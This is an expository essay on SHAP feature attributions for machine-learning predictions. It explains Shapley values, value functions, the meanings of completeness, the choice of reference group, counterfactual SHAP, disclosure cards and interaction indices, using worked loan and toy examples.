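# Feature-attribution explanations of model decisions: what SHAP leaves out and what its extensions add

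## How SHAP divides a prediction, and what a complete explanation could mean

A machine-learning model is a function that turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output, called a prediction. The features might include a person's age and income, and the prediction might be the probability that the person will repay a loan. Developers fit the model to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and the resulting function can be too complicated for anyone, including its developers, to see why an applicant got a particular probability. Feature-attribution methods address this problem by assigning each feature a number for a single prediction, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

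SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is among the most widely used of these methods. It gives each feature a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction and an average prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults a model for chronic heart disease about a 43-year-old patient and finds a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. This means that age contributes −0.22 to the difference between the patient's predicted score and the average score. The meaning of that contribution depends on which average the software used and how it determined age's share of the difference.

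### From dividing winnings to dividing predictions

The rule for the shares comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain by acting together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a joint gain among players who contributed unequally to it. When this method is applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the gain. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* traces the use of this idea for single predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010).

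Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to fix a failure in earlier general-purpose methods, which hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. If a model computes "1 OR 1", hiding either 1 leaves the answer at 1, so both features appear irrelevant even though they alone produced the answer. To avoid this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko examined the expected output for every subset of features, and they proved that their way of dividing the results among the features coincides with Shapley's rule.

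Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP and made a more general argument. They observed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. One of them, LIME, fits a simple linear model around the case being explained. They showed that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable.

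### The value function

Applying Shapley's rule requires knowing what every subset of players would earn by itself. Models do not provide these values directly. A loan model, for example, takes age, income and all its other inputs at once, and most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP therefore uses a value function, v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are available. The set S is called a coalition, and the features outside it count as absent.

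The common recipe fills the gaps from reference data, a collection of other examples, often rows of the training set. Take one row. Overwrite the features in S with the values from the case at hand and leave the rest of the row alone. Run the model on this hybrid, do the same with the other rows, and average the outputs. If f is the model, x the case and z a reference row, then

v(S) = average over z of f(x on the features in S, z on all the others).

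If S contains only income, v(S) is the average score that the people in the reference data would get if each had this applicant's income. If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction over the reference data. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the model's prediction for this applicant.

Günther and colleagues note that the Python package shap implements this version, which the technical literature calls interventional. Standard SHAP applies it to the model's own output and gives one number per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead averaged over all possible values of the absent features with equal weight. Lundberg and Lee defined v as a conditional expectation, roughly the average over examples that share the case's known values, and suggested computing it by assuming that features are independent. When features are correlated, the choice of how to fill in absent features can change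 the scores, so *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats it as a modelling decision, separate from numerical approximation.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Imagine revealing the features of a case one at a time, in some order. Each time a feature i joins the coalition S of features already revealed, the expected output moves from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}). That step is the marginal contribution of i in this order. A different order can give a different step, since what income adds may depend on whether age is already on the table. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of the steps over all orders:

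φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of all n! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, because there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With two features, each of the two possible coalitions gets weight 1/2. With three, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other features get 1/3 each, and the two single-feature coalitions get 1/6 each. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty features, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

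The case for this particular average rests on four axioms, and Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all of them.

Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to the prediction minus the reference average. Shapley values meet this requirement because the steps in any order lead from v with nothing revealed to v with everything revealed, so they always add up to that difference, and averaging over orders leaves the total unchanged. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that would change v by the same amount whichever coalition they joined. The null-player rule gives zero to a feature that never changes v. Linearity requires that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values.

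Lists of the axioms vary. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has only three, because its efficiency axiom already contains the null-player rule. That axiom requires the shares within a coalition T to sum to v(T) whenever players outside T never make a difference. If player i never makes a difference, the axiom applies both to the full set of players and to the full set without i. The two totals are equal, so i's share must be zero. Lundberg and Lee use a different set of three. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency. "Missingness" gives zero to features absent from the original input. "Consistency" requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition.

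The uniqueness theorem is a strength of SHAP, though it covers less than its reputation suggests. It singles out one way to divide a given value function v, but it doesn't establish which v to use, and it assumes that an explanation should consist of one number per feature.

### Two cases with the same score

A model with two features is enough to show how much information a single number can leave out. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations appear equally often in the reference data. The features are then independent, so the conditional definition of v gives the same values as the standard method.

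In Case A the model computes "x1 OR x2" and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. In Case B the model computes "x1 AND x2" and the input is (1, 0), so the output is 0.

| Features available | v in Case A (OR at 1, 1) | v in Case B (AND at 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four input combinations satisfy OR, which gives the 0.75 at the top of Case A. Once either feature is known to be 1, the output must be 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises v by 0.25, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 0.125, and the two scores sum to 0.25, the distance from 0.75 to 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko work through this same case to show that their method fixes the "1 OR 1" failure.

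One combination in four satisfies AND, so Case B starts from 0.25. If x1 comes first, it raises v to 0.5, and x2 then lowers it by 0.5 to 0. If x2 comes first, it lowers v from 0.25 to 0, and x1 then changes nothing. The averages are 0.125 for x1 and −0.375 for x2, which sum to −0.25, as efficiency requires.

So x1 scores 0.125 in both cases, although its role differs. Suppose x1 is a steady job and x2 is a guarantor. One bank lends to anyone who has either, and it approves an applicant who has both. Either one alone would have been enough. Another bank requires both, and it rejects an applicant who has a job but no guarantor. Here the job makes no difference, because the bank would reject the applicant without a guarantor whether or not they had a job. A reader who sees "job: +0.125" cannot tell which of these situations it describes.

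The arithmetic is correct. Someone who knew only that the second applicant had a job would be right to raise the estimated chance of approval from 0.25 to 0.5, and SHAP credits the job with half of that rise because the job comes first in half of the orders. But the formula doesn't determine whether an explanation of a refusal should include such a credit.

### Four meanings of "complete"

Critics and defenders of SHAP often misunderstand each other because "complete" has at least four meanings in this literature. An explanation may be complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, if it lists every joint effect, if it names every logically relevant feature and no others, or if it states the assumptions behind its scores. Standard SHAP guarantees only the first.

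The adding-up sense is the best-supported meaning of "complete." In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that accumulates the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. They used "completeness" for the requirement that attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two inputs. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) treats completeness and efficiency as two names for the same property. Sundararajan and colleagues described completeness only as a sanity check that the accounting is somewhat comprehensive, and said it matters most where people use the score as a quantity, such as an insurance premium.

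Many accounts of one prediction can be complete in the sense that their attributions add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first feature, which limits the result. The Shapley method assigns 1/2 to each feature, because neither can raise the minimum until the other has risen too. Both accounts are complete, and the paper calls a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

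Listing joint effects is a stricter standard for a complete explanation. An interaction term is the part of a prediction that a set of features produces together, beyond what its smaller subsets produce. Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive their scores from such terms. In Case A, each feature alone moves v by 0.25, but the two together also move it by only 0.25, so the joint term is −0.25, which corrects for the double counting in the single terms. The method then splits the joint term equally, and each feature ends with 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. In Case B, the single terms are 0.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2, and the joint term is again −0.25. Feature x1 gets the same score in both cases because neither its own term nor its half of the joint term changes. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses an equivalent pair of cases to show that the joint term alone cannot distinguish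 them either, because it is −0.25 in both although the logic is opposite.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify dividing an interaction's effect equally among its features because the interaction would not exist without each of them. The axioms require the same split, since the features in a purely joint effect are interchangeable and every other feature contributes nothing to it. But you cannot recover the separate effects from the scores alone. A feature may score 0.125 because it has an effect of 0.25 on its own and receives half of a −0.25 interaction, or because it contributes 0.125 regardless of the other features. With ten features, SHAP combines up to 1,023 individual and interaction effects into ten scores.

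How much is lost depends on the model. An additive model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, so it has no joint terms to lose. Each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature, as Günther and colleagues point out. In other models, it can also change with the values of the other features, which matters to the doctor in their example. Suppose the 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value for age of −0.22, while 53-year-old patients have values near zero. This difference doesn't establish that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient ten years later. Günther and colleagues show a patient for whom that inference fails. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, but raising this patient's age in the model while keeping everything else fixed lowers the prediction.

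Logical completeness instead concerns which features are enough to fix the decision. A set of features is sufficient if their actual values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped is an abductive explanation. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. In Case A, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are each sufficient alone, so both features are relevant, and both have nonzero scores. In Case B, x2 = 0 is sufficient alone and is the only abductive explanation, so x1 is irrelevant, but SHAP still gives x1 a score of 0.125.

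The null-player rule doesn't prevent this mismatch, because it applies only to features that never change the expected output in any coalition, and x1 changes it when x2 is unknown. Logical irrelevance is a weaker condition that concerns only this one input. Mismatches also occur in the other direction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a classification example and a regression example in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of exactly 0, while the irrelevant features have nonzero scores. The paper calls such scores misleading for human decision makers. This criticism assumes that readers take a SHAP score to describe what fixes the decision. The 0.125 in Case B would not mislead someone who wanted to know how each feature shifts an average.

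Disclosure means reporting the choices behind an explanation along with its numbers. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, argues that an explanation is incomplete without a structured statement of these choices, and proposes a "Shapley Card" for it. The card includes the purpose of the explanation, the output it explains, the reference data and the method for filling in absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the wider field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and reach a similar position. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

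If each feature in Case A equals 1 in 90 per cent of the reference data, independently of the other, and the model and input stay the same, the average output rises from 0.75 to 0.99 and each SHAP value drops from 0.125 to 0.005. Both pairs of scores are correct, and each pair adds up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and the average output. The features look twenty-five times less important because most of the comparison group already has what this applicant has, which the applicant can't tell from the scores alone. Disclosure would provide this information but wouldn't change the scores. Even if the card listed every assumption in Case B, x1's score would still be 0.125.

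## The view that SHAP is enough once its question is stated

Defenders of standard SHAP can accept that the job scores 0.125 in Case B and deny that anything has gone wrong. They can argue that the score was computed for a different question, and that a reader who wants to know why this bank refused this applicant should run SHAP with different settings. On this view, the remedy for misleading scores is to choose and state a question, and keep one number per feature.

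Part of the case is practical, because a US lender that refuses credit has to disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in its *Comment for 1002.9* on this duty, considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Such a notice has room for four features and their scores, but not for hundreds of joint effects.

The scores are also easy to check in simple models. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* points out that in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product over the reference data. The post argues that practitioners who wait for a perfect definition of attribution will never explain anything.

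The main argument for this view is that two SHAP explanations of one prediction can disagree about which features matter, and even about whether a feature helped, without either being wrong. People usually explain an event by contrast with something that did not happen. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) takes this point from the social sciences and gives the form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the event and Q is what did not happen. Two explanations with different Qs answer different questions, so their disagreement is not in itself a reason to distrust them.

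### One applicant, two comparison groups

Suppose a lender's score is 2 × income + savings, in convenient units. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 1 scores 7. Income averages 2 among all applicants and 4 among approved applicants, while savings average 2 in both groups. Because the model is linear, SHAP needs only these averages from the reference data.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
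|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6 | 10 |
| Income | 2 × (3 − 2) = +2 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Savings | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Sum of attributions | +1 | −3 |

The attribution to income changes sign, although the model and the applicant stay the same, because the applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one. Pliatsika proves that when the reference data change, the sum of the attributions changes by the difference between the two average predictions. Here that difference is 4, and all of it falls on income because the two groups have the same average savings. The rule gives the total change but doesn't determine how it is divided among the features.

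The Shapley axioms don't favour one column over the other, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) conclude that the person receiving the explanation should choose the reference group deliberately. If grading software gives a student a B+, they suggest comparing the student's work with submissions that earned an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions.

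In a test of this approach, a model of loan defaults trained on data from the lending company Lending Club gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. When SHAP compared the borrower with all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, it assigned 0.00 each to credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. When it compared the borrower with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, it assigned them 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Changing the comparison group therefore changed the minor reasons but not the main one, the number of recently opened accounts, which received 0.10 in the first comparison and 0.11 in the second.

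Merrick and Taly also prove that a SHAP value relative to a group is the average of the SHAP values relative to each member alone. This gives the score a clear meaning, but an average can hide large attributions of opposite sign, so even an explicit question can be too broad for one number per feature. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60 per cent of the one-to-one comparisons, and its positive and negative attributions largely cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread before relying on an average, and splitting the reference cases into clusters that give similar attributions.

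### The settings that make up a question

The reference group is one setting among several. Pliatsika's general definition keeps the Shapley formula and puts a more flexible value function into it:

v(S) = average of g(f, x′, A) over hybrid cases x′ drawn from p_S

Here f is the model, and the target function g turns the model's output into the quantity to explain. A holds any extra information g needs, such as the other candidates' scores when the quantity is a rank. The distribution p_S produces the hybrids from the case and the reference data D. Z is the list of features that receive scores, which can differ from the model's inputs.

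In standard SHAP, g leaves the output unchanged and Z contains the model's inputs. Conditional and causal methods of filling in absent features change p_S. Changing Z changes which players share the total. For example, an analyst might merge systolic and diastolic blood pressure into one feature because treatment usually changes both, or leave out age when the aim is to advise someone on what to change.

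The target g and the reference data D are easy to confuse. If D contains the A− students, the hybrids take feature values from those students. If g equals 1 when the model awards an A− and 0 otherwise, a hybrid counts as a success only if the model gives it exactly an A−, wherever its values came from. When a model has several outputs, the user must choose a target. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any attribution rule satisfying the Shapley axioms must handle each output separately. A classifier that gives probabilities for "no", "maybe" and "yes" therefore has three sets of SHAP values.

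Pliatsika illustrates the settings with artificial data whose rules are known. A survival show sorts 28,000 applicants by muscle mass, height and gender. Applicants with a muscle mass of 50 or less get a "no", and those above 100 get a "yes". Between those values, every man gets a "maybe", but a woman gets one only if her height is above 50 on the data's artificial scale. A neural network learned these rules with 99.3 per cent accuracy and rejected a woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height of 47.

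With the whole training set as reference data, SHAP ranked muscle mass first and also gave gender a high score. Pliatsika then made "maybe" the target and used only applicants who had received a "maybe" as reference data. Muscle mass no longer contributed, and gender became the main reason. The rules support this answer for an agent asking why the woman missed the waiting list, because her muscle mass was sufficient and a man with the same measurements would have got a "maybe". The choice of settings could affect whether an auditor sees discrimination. But Pliatsika changed the target and the reference data together, so the example doesn't separate their effects.

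### Explaining a contrast, a gap or a failure

With a different target, SHAP can also explain things other than a single output. In *Generalized SHAP*, Bowen and Ungar (2020) compute a chosen function g for a sample of cases and again for background data, then use Shapley's rule to divide the difference among the features.

One use is to ask why a model chose one class and not another. Bowen and Ungar took irises that their model had classified as Versicolour. They let g be the probability that every flower in the sample is Versicolour, given that all are Versicolour or all are Setosa. This probability was 100 per cent for the sample and 65 per cent for the background data, which left 35 percentage points to divide among the features. With Virginica as the alternative, there were 58 points to divide. Petal length received the largest share in both comparisons, and its share was larger against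 Virginica.

The same method can explain why predictions differ between two groups. Bowen and Ungar trained a model on COMPAS data, a set of criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending. The model predicted that 65 per cent of Black people and 40 per cent of White people in the data would reoffend, a relative gap of 63 per cent. Shuffling the data removed the gap. The method attributed the largest shares of the gap to prior convictions, age and race. A SHAP explanation of one defendant's score could not provide this breakdown, because the gap is between groups.

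To find out why a model failed, the user chooses a g that measures its accuracy. Bowen and Ungar built a model of US economic growth and scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the average. R² was 0.40 for the training years, 1975 to 2007, and −3.13 for 2008 and 2009. By comparing the features' shares in the two periods, they identified the high volume of real estate loans before the crisis as a cause of the failure. The evidence is thin because the failure covers only two annual forecasts. Also, shuffled data gave an R² of −3.94, so the attributions for the crisis years add up to an improvement of 0.81 over that baseline, rather than to the drop in accuracy that the user wanted to understand.

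### Taking the reference from the other outcome

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) keeps the model's output as the target but chooses new reference data for each applicant. For a rejected applicant, its method, CF-SHAP, uses similar people in the training data whom the model accepts, and the main experiments used the 100 nearest. The rest of the calculation is standard SHAP, so the scores still sum to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference data.

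This choice removes the disputed credit in Case B. The bank that requires both a job and a guarantor approves only one combination, (1, 1), so that is the only reference. Switching this approved applicant's job status to the rejected applicant's changes nothing, since both have jobs, but removing the guarantor turns the approval into a refusal. The job therefore scores 0 and the guarantor −1. In Case A the only combination with the other outcome is (0, 0), and each feature scores 0.5. The job's score now differs between the two cases, whereas it was the same under the standard settings.

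An applicant still can't tell from a SHAP score whether to raise or lower a feature. Albini and colleagues show two rejected applicants with similar SHAP values, one of whom should raise a feature while the other should lower it. They therefore attach a "derived trend" to each score, which is +1 if the reference cases have a higher average value for that feature than the applicant, −1 if lower, and 0 if equal. In the lending example with approved applicants as the reference, the trend is +1 for both income and savings. This addition is a concession to SHAP's critics, because one number per feature was not enough for giving advice.

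Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on two credit datasets and one on wine quality. They simulated users who changed only the top few features that counted against them, in the direction of the trend, until the decision flipped. They measured the size of each change in percentiles of the features. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP led to a smaller change more often than a larger one when compared with using the whole training set, the cases with the other true label or the cases with the other prediction as the reference set. Some of this advantage may come from the trends, because CF-SHAP had directions specific to each case, while the alternatives had one direction per feature for the whole dataset. The result also depends on the assumption that people respond to explanations as the simulated users did.

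### The Shapley Card and the reporting checklist

If the settings define the question, readers need the settings along with the scores. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the scores because attributions from different baselines may not correlate.

Pliatsika's Shapley Card has eight entries, shown here for the applicant with a score of 7. "Intended context" gives the reason for producing the explanation, which might be advice after a refusal. "Explicand" identifies the case, which would be the applicant with values (3, 1). "Model" covers the model and its inputs, in this case 2 × income + savings. "Target" (g) would be the score, "reference" (D) the approved applicants, and "attributes" (Z) income and savings. "Assumptions" covers p_S and would state that absent features were filled in regardless of the known ones. "Other" covers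 the implementation and any approximation error, and would state that the calculation was exact.

Sarpong and Commey offer their ten-item checklist as a proposal and illustrate it with a credit-risk model.

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output explained | Gradient-boosted trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| 2. Features, their grouping and any changes for display | 14 columns of the credit dataset |
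| 3. Reference data | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| 4. Value function | Absent features filled in regardless of known ones |
| 5. How the method covers coalitions | TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for tree models |
| 6. Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry and five others satisfied |
| 7. Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation, no sampling error |
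| 8. Sanity checks | Passed: attributions change when the model's weights are random |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity, an error measure, of 0.012 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The card begins with the purpose of the explanation, which the checklist leaves out, but it has no entry for the tests of the scores in items 8 to 10 of the checklist. The credit-risk example falls short of item 9, which requires measures of both faithfulness and stability, because it measures only faithfulness. Its statement of "no sampling error" applies only to the 1,000 chosen rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* notes that another draw of reference rows can produce a different explanation.

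### Who chooses the question

An author can complete a card without having asked the right question. Pliatsika suggests using the whole population as the reference for an audit and similar people for advice on what to change, but leaves a full set of guidelines to future research. Some researchers would prefer one standard configuration for everyone, which would make explanations comparable and spare readers the technical detail. Pliatsika replies that a universal configuration would impose one question on people who may have others. But standardisation would also prevent a lender from picking the most convenient configuration, and this reply doesn't address that advantage.

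That risk is central to the objection Bordt, Finck and colleagues raise in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). A bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests, and the bank usually produces the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can select from many possible explanations in ways the applicant can't detect. They think an outside examiner with enough access to check the explanation would do better to test the model's decisions directly. They exempt cooperative settings such as debugging, where the person choosing the question also wants the answer.

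US credit rules already give lenders a choice of this kind. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender using a scoring system may select its reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. The lender may not omit a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the comparison. In the lending example, suppose the people who barely passed have averages of (4, 2). If the lender compares the applicant with them, income is the main reason for refusal, followed by savings. If it uses all applicants instead, savings is the only reason, because the applicant's income is above average.

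Defenders of disclosure can reply that applicants can at least challenge a choice they have been told about. An applicant who learns that the bank used all applicants as the reference can ask for a comparison with approved ones, which they would not know to do from a list of scores alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to contest certain automated decisions, and disclosure could make that right easier to use.

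How much easier contesting becomes depends on what it requires. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. A card alone rarely meets that standard. Replacing the reference group changes the explanation but not the score of 7, so the applicant still has to find an error or an illegitimate reason. Huang and Grote stress that this burden falls on the person affected, and they doubt that counterfactual explanations are an efficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" cases on the model. A similar right to request another reference group would take some of the choice away from the bank.

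Even when both sides accept the question, SHAP can give the same scores for two different decision rules. Suppose two banks approve an applicant who has a job and a guarantor. The first bank accepts either qualification, and the second requires both. If the question is why each bank approved this applicant and not the people it refuses, the job and the guarantor score 0.5 each at both banks. The scores don't show that losing the job would make only the second bank refuse the applicant.

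## The view that interactions between features must be reported

An interaction term distinguishes the two banks whose SHAP scores matched. The bank that accepts either qualification refuses only people who have neither. Giving them the applicant's job would raise the output from 0 to 1, and so would giving them a guarantor. The separate effects add up to 2, but the job and the guarantor together raise the output by only 1, so the interaction term is 1 − 2 = −1. It is negative because either qualification can replace the other. The bank that requires both refuses people with neither qualification, only a job, or only a guarantor. Suppose these groups are equally large. Giving everyone in them a job would qualify a third of them, and so would giving everyone a guarantor. The separate effects add up to 2/3, and the two together raise the output by 1, so the interaction term is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3.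 It is positive because neither qualification is enough without the other.

On this view, SHAP's fault is that it gives each feature only one number. Most of the methods below keep SHAP's value function and add joint effects to the explanation. The list of joint effects can be extremely long, and these methods differ mainly in how they shorten it.

### The discrete derivative and the Möbius decomposition

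The basic tool is the discrete derivative, which measures how v changes when features join a coalition T. For a single feature it is the marginal contribution from the Shapley formula. For two features i and j it is

Δᵢⱼ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This equals the change that i makes when j is present, minus the change that i makes when j is absent. It is zero if neither feature affects what the other contributes. For three features, the derivative is the change in the pair's derivative when the third feature joins, and the same step extends it to a set S of any size:

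Δ_S v(T) = sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T ∪ L)

The interaction term of S, also called its Möbius term, is Δ_S v evaluated at the empty coalition, written a(S) = Δ_S v(∅). For any coalition, v is the sum of the Möbius terms of its subsets, so the terms of all sets add up to the prediction. The two cases from the start have four terms each.

| Möbius term | Case A (OR at 1, 1) | Case B (AND at 1, 0) |
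|---|---|---|
| Empty set (reference average) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| x1 and x2 jointly | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sum (the model's output) | 1 | 0 |

SHAP's equal division of joint terms extends to sets of any size. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, write this as

φᵢ = sum over all sets S containing i of a(S) / |S|

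SHAP splits a joint term equally among its features because it averages over the orders in which features can join the coalition. A joint term enters v only when the last member of its set joins, and each member is last equally often. x1's own term and the joint term are the same in both cases, so a reader can tell the two cases apart only by x2's own term.

A SHAP value of zero can also hide a strong effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds, and 0 otherwise. Both conditions hold in the case being explained, and neither holds in the reference case. Whichever condition is added first raises v by 1, and the second lowers it by 1, so each condition's contribution averages to 0 over the two orders. Yet removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1. The Möbius terms are 1, 1 and −2, which at least show that large effects have cancelled out.

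Joint effects are common in models that read text. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explained a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In a review that began "I have never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was strongly positive (0.818). In another review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their interaction was negative (−0.375). Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, also found that interactions captured negation in a sentiment model. In their model of house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes, so when two features each lowered the predicted price, their interaction usually raised it. They attribute this to correlation between the features.

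### Pairwise terms for SHAP

Grabisch and Roubens (1999) proposed the Shapley interaction index, which averages the discrete derivative over coalitions as the Shapley value averages marginal contributions. For a pair, imagine merging i and j into one player and placing all the players in a random order. The index is the average of Δᵢⱼ v(T), where T is the set of features that come before the merged player:

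I(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ v(T)

The sum runs over every coalition T that contains neither i nor j. Tsai and colleagues explain that this is the only index that satisfies versions of linearity, symmetry and the null-player rule for interactions, gives single features their Shapley values, and satisfies a recursive axiom. For pairs, the recursive axiom requires the interaction between i and j to equal i's Shapley value when j is always present minus i's Shapley value when j is always absent.

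The index doesn't satisfy efficiency, because the Shapley values of the single features already add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the reference average, and any pair terms are added to that total.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, restored the sum with SHAP interaction values. They give half of each pair's index to either feature and subtract these halves from the feature's SHAP value. What remains is the feature's main effect:

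main effect of i = φᵢ − ½ × sum over j of I(i, j)

The main effects and pair terms then add up to the same total as the SHAP values. In Case A, each feature's main effect is 0.25 and the pair term is −0.25. These equal the Möbius terms because, with only two features, there is no set larger than the pair.

Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to a mortality model trained on health data from 9,932 people followed for up to 20 years. People with the same systolic blood pressure had different SHAP values for it, so a plot of SHAP value against blood pressure showed a wide band of points instead of a line. After the researchers removed the interactions, the main effects lay close to a single curve. The interaction with age accounted for most of the spread, because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk of death more in younger people.

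The same paper contains evidence that people find SHAP's equal split natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which a fever and a cough together raised a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, which matches the SHAP values. The Möbius terms are 20 for the fever, 20 for the cough and 20 for having both, but participants could not have given that answer even if they had preferred it, because the task offered no way to credit the combination.

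### Where the indices disagree

With more than two features, a list of single features and pairs may leave out larger joint effects, so each index needs a rule for handling them. For example, suppose a model multiplies three features, x1 × x2 × x3, and its output for the input (1, 1, 1) is explained against a single reference case, (0, 0, 0). The output stays at 0 until all three features are known and then rises to 1, so the only nonzero Möbius term is a three-way term of 1. SHAP splits this term equally, giving each feature 1/3.

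The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP interaction values to groups of up to n features. Order one gives SHAP values, and order two gives SHAP interaction values. At each higher order, the terms for the largest groups equal the Shapley interaction index, and the terms for smaller groups are corrected to keep the total the same. The corrections use the Bernoulli numbers as coefficients. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. At order two, each pair's interaction is 0 when the third feature is absent and 1 when it is present, which averages to 1/2. The three pairs sum to 3/2, but the total must be 1, so each feature gets −1/6. These scores are negative because of the correction, even though no feature ever lowers the model's output.

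The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency and adds an interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if a set of features has only a joint effect, no smaller subset below the explanation's highest order may receive any of that effect. Only one index satisfies these axioms together with linearity, symmetry and the null-player rule. At order two, a feature's term is its effect when it joins the empty coalition, which here is 0. A pair's term is its derivative at the set of features that come before both members in an ordering, averaged over all orderings. The third feature comes first in a third of the orderings, so each pair gets 1/3. The name refers to the Taylor series in calculus, because the lower-order terms come from derivatives at the starting point and the highest-order terms account for the remainder.

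Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, begins with a fitting criterion. For every coalition S, the terms of the sets inside S should sum to approximately v(S). The method finds the terms that minimise the weighted squared error

sum over S of μ(S) × [ v(S) − sum of the terms of sets inside S ]²

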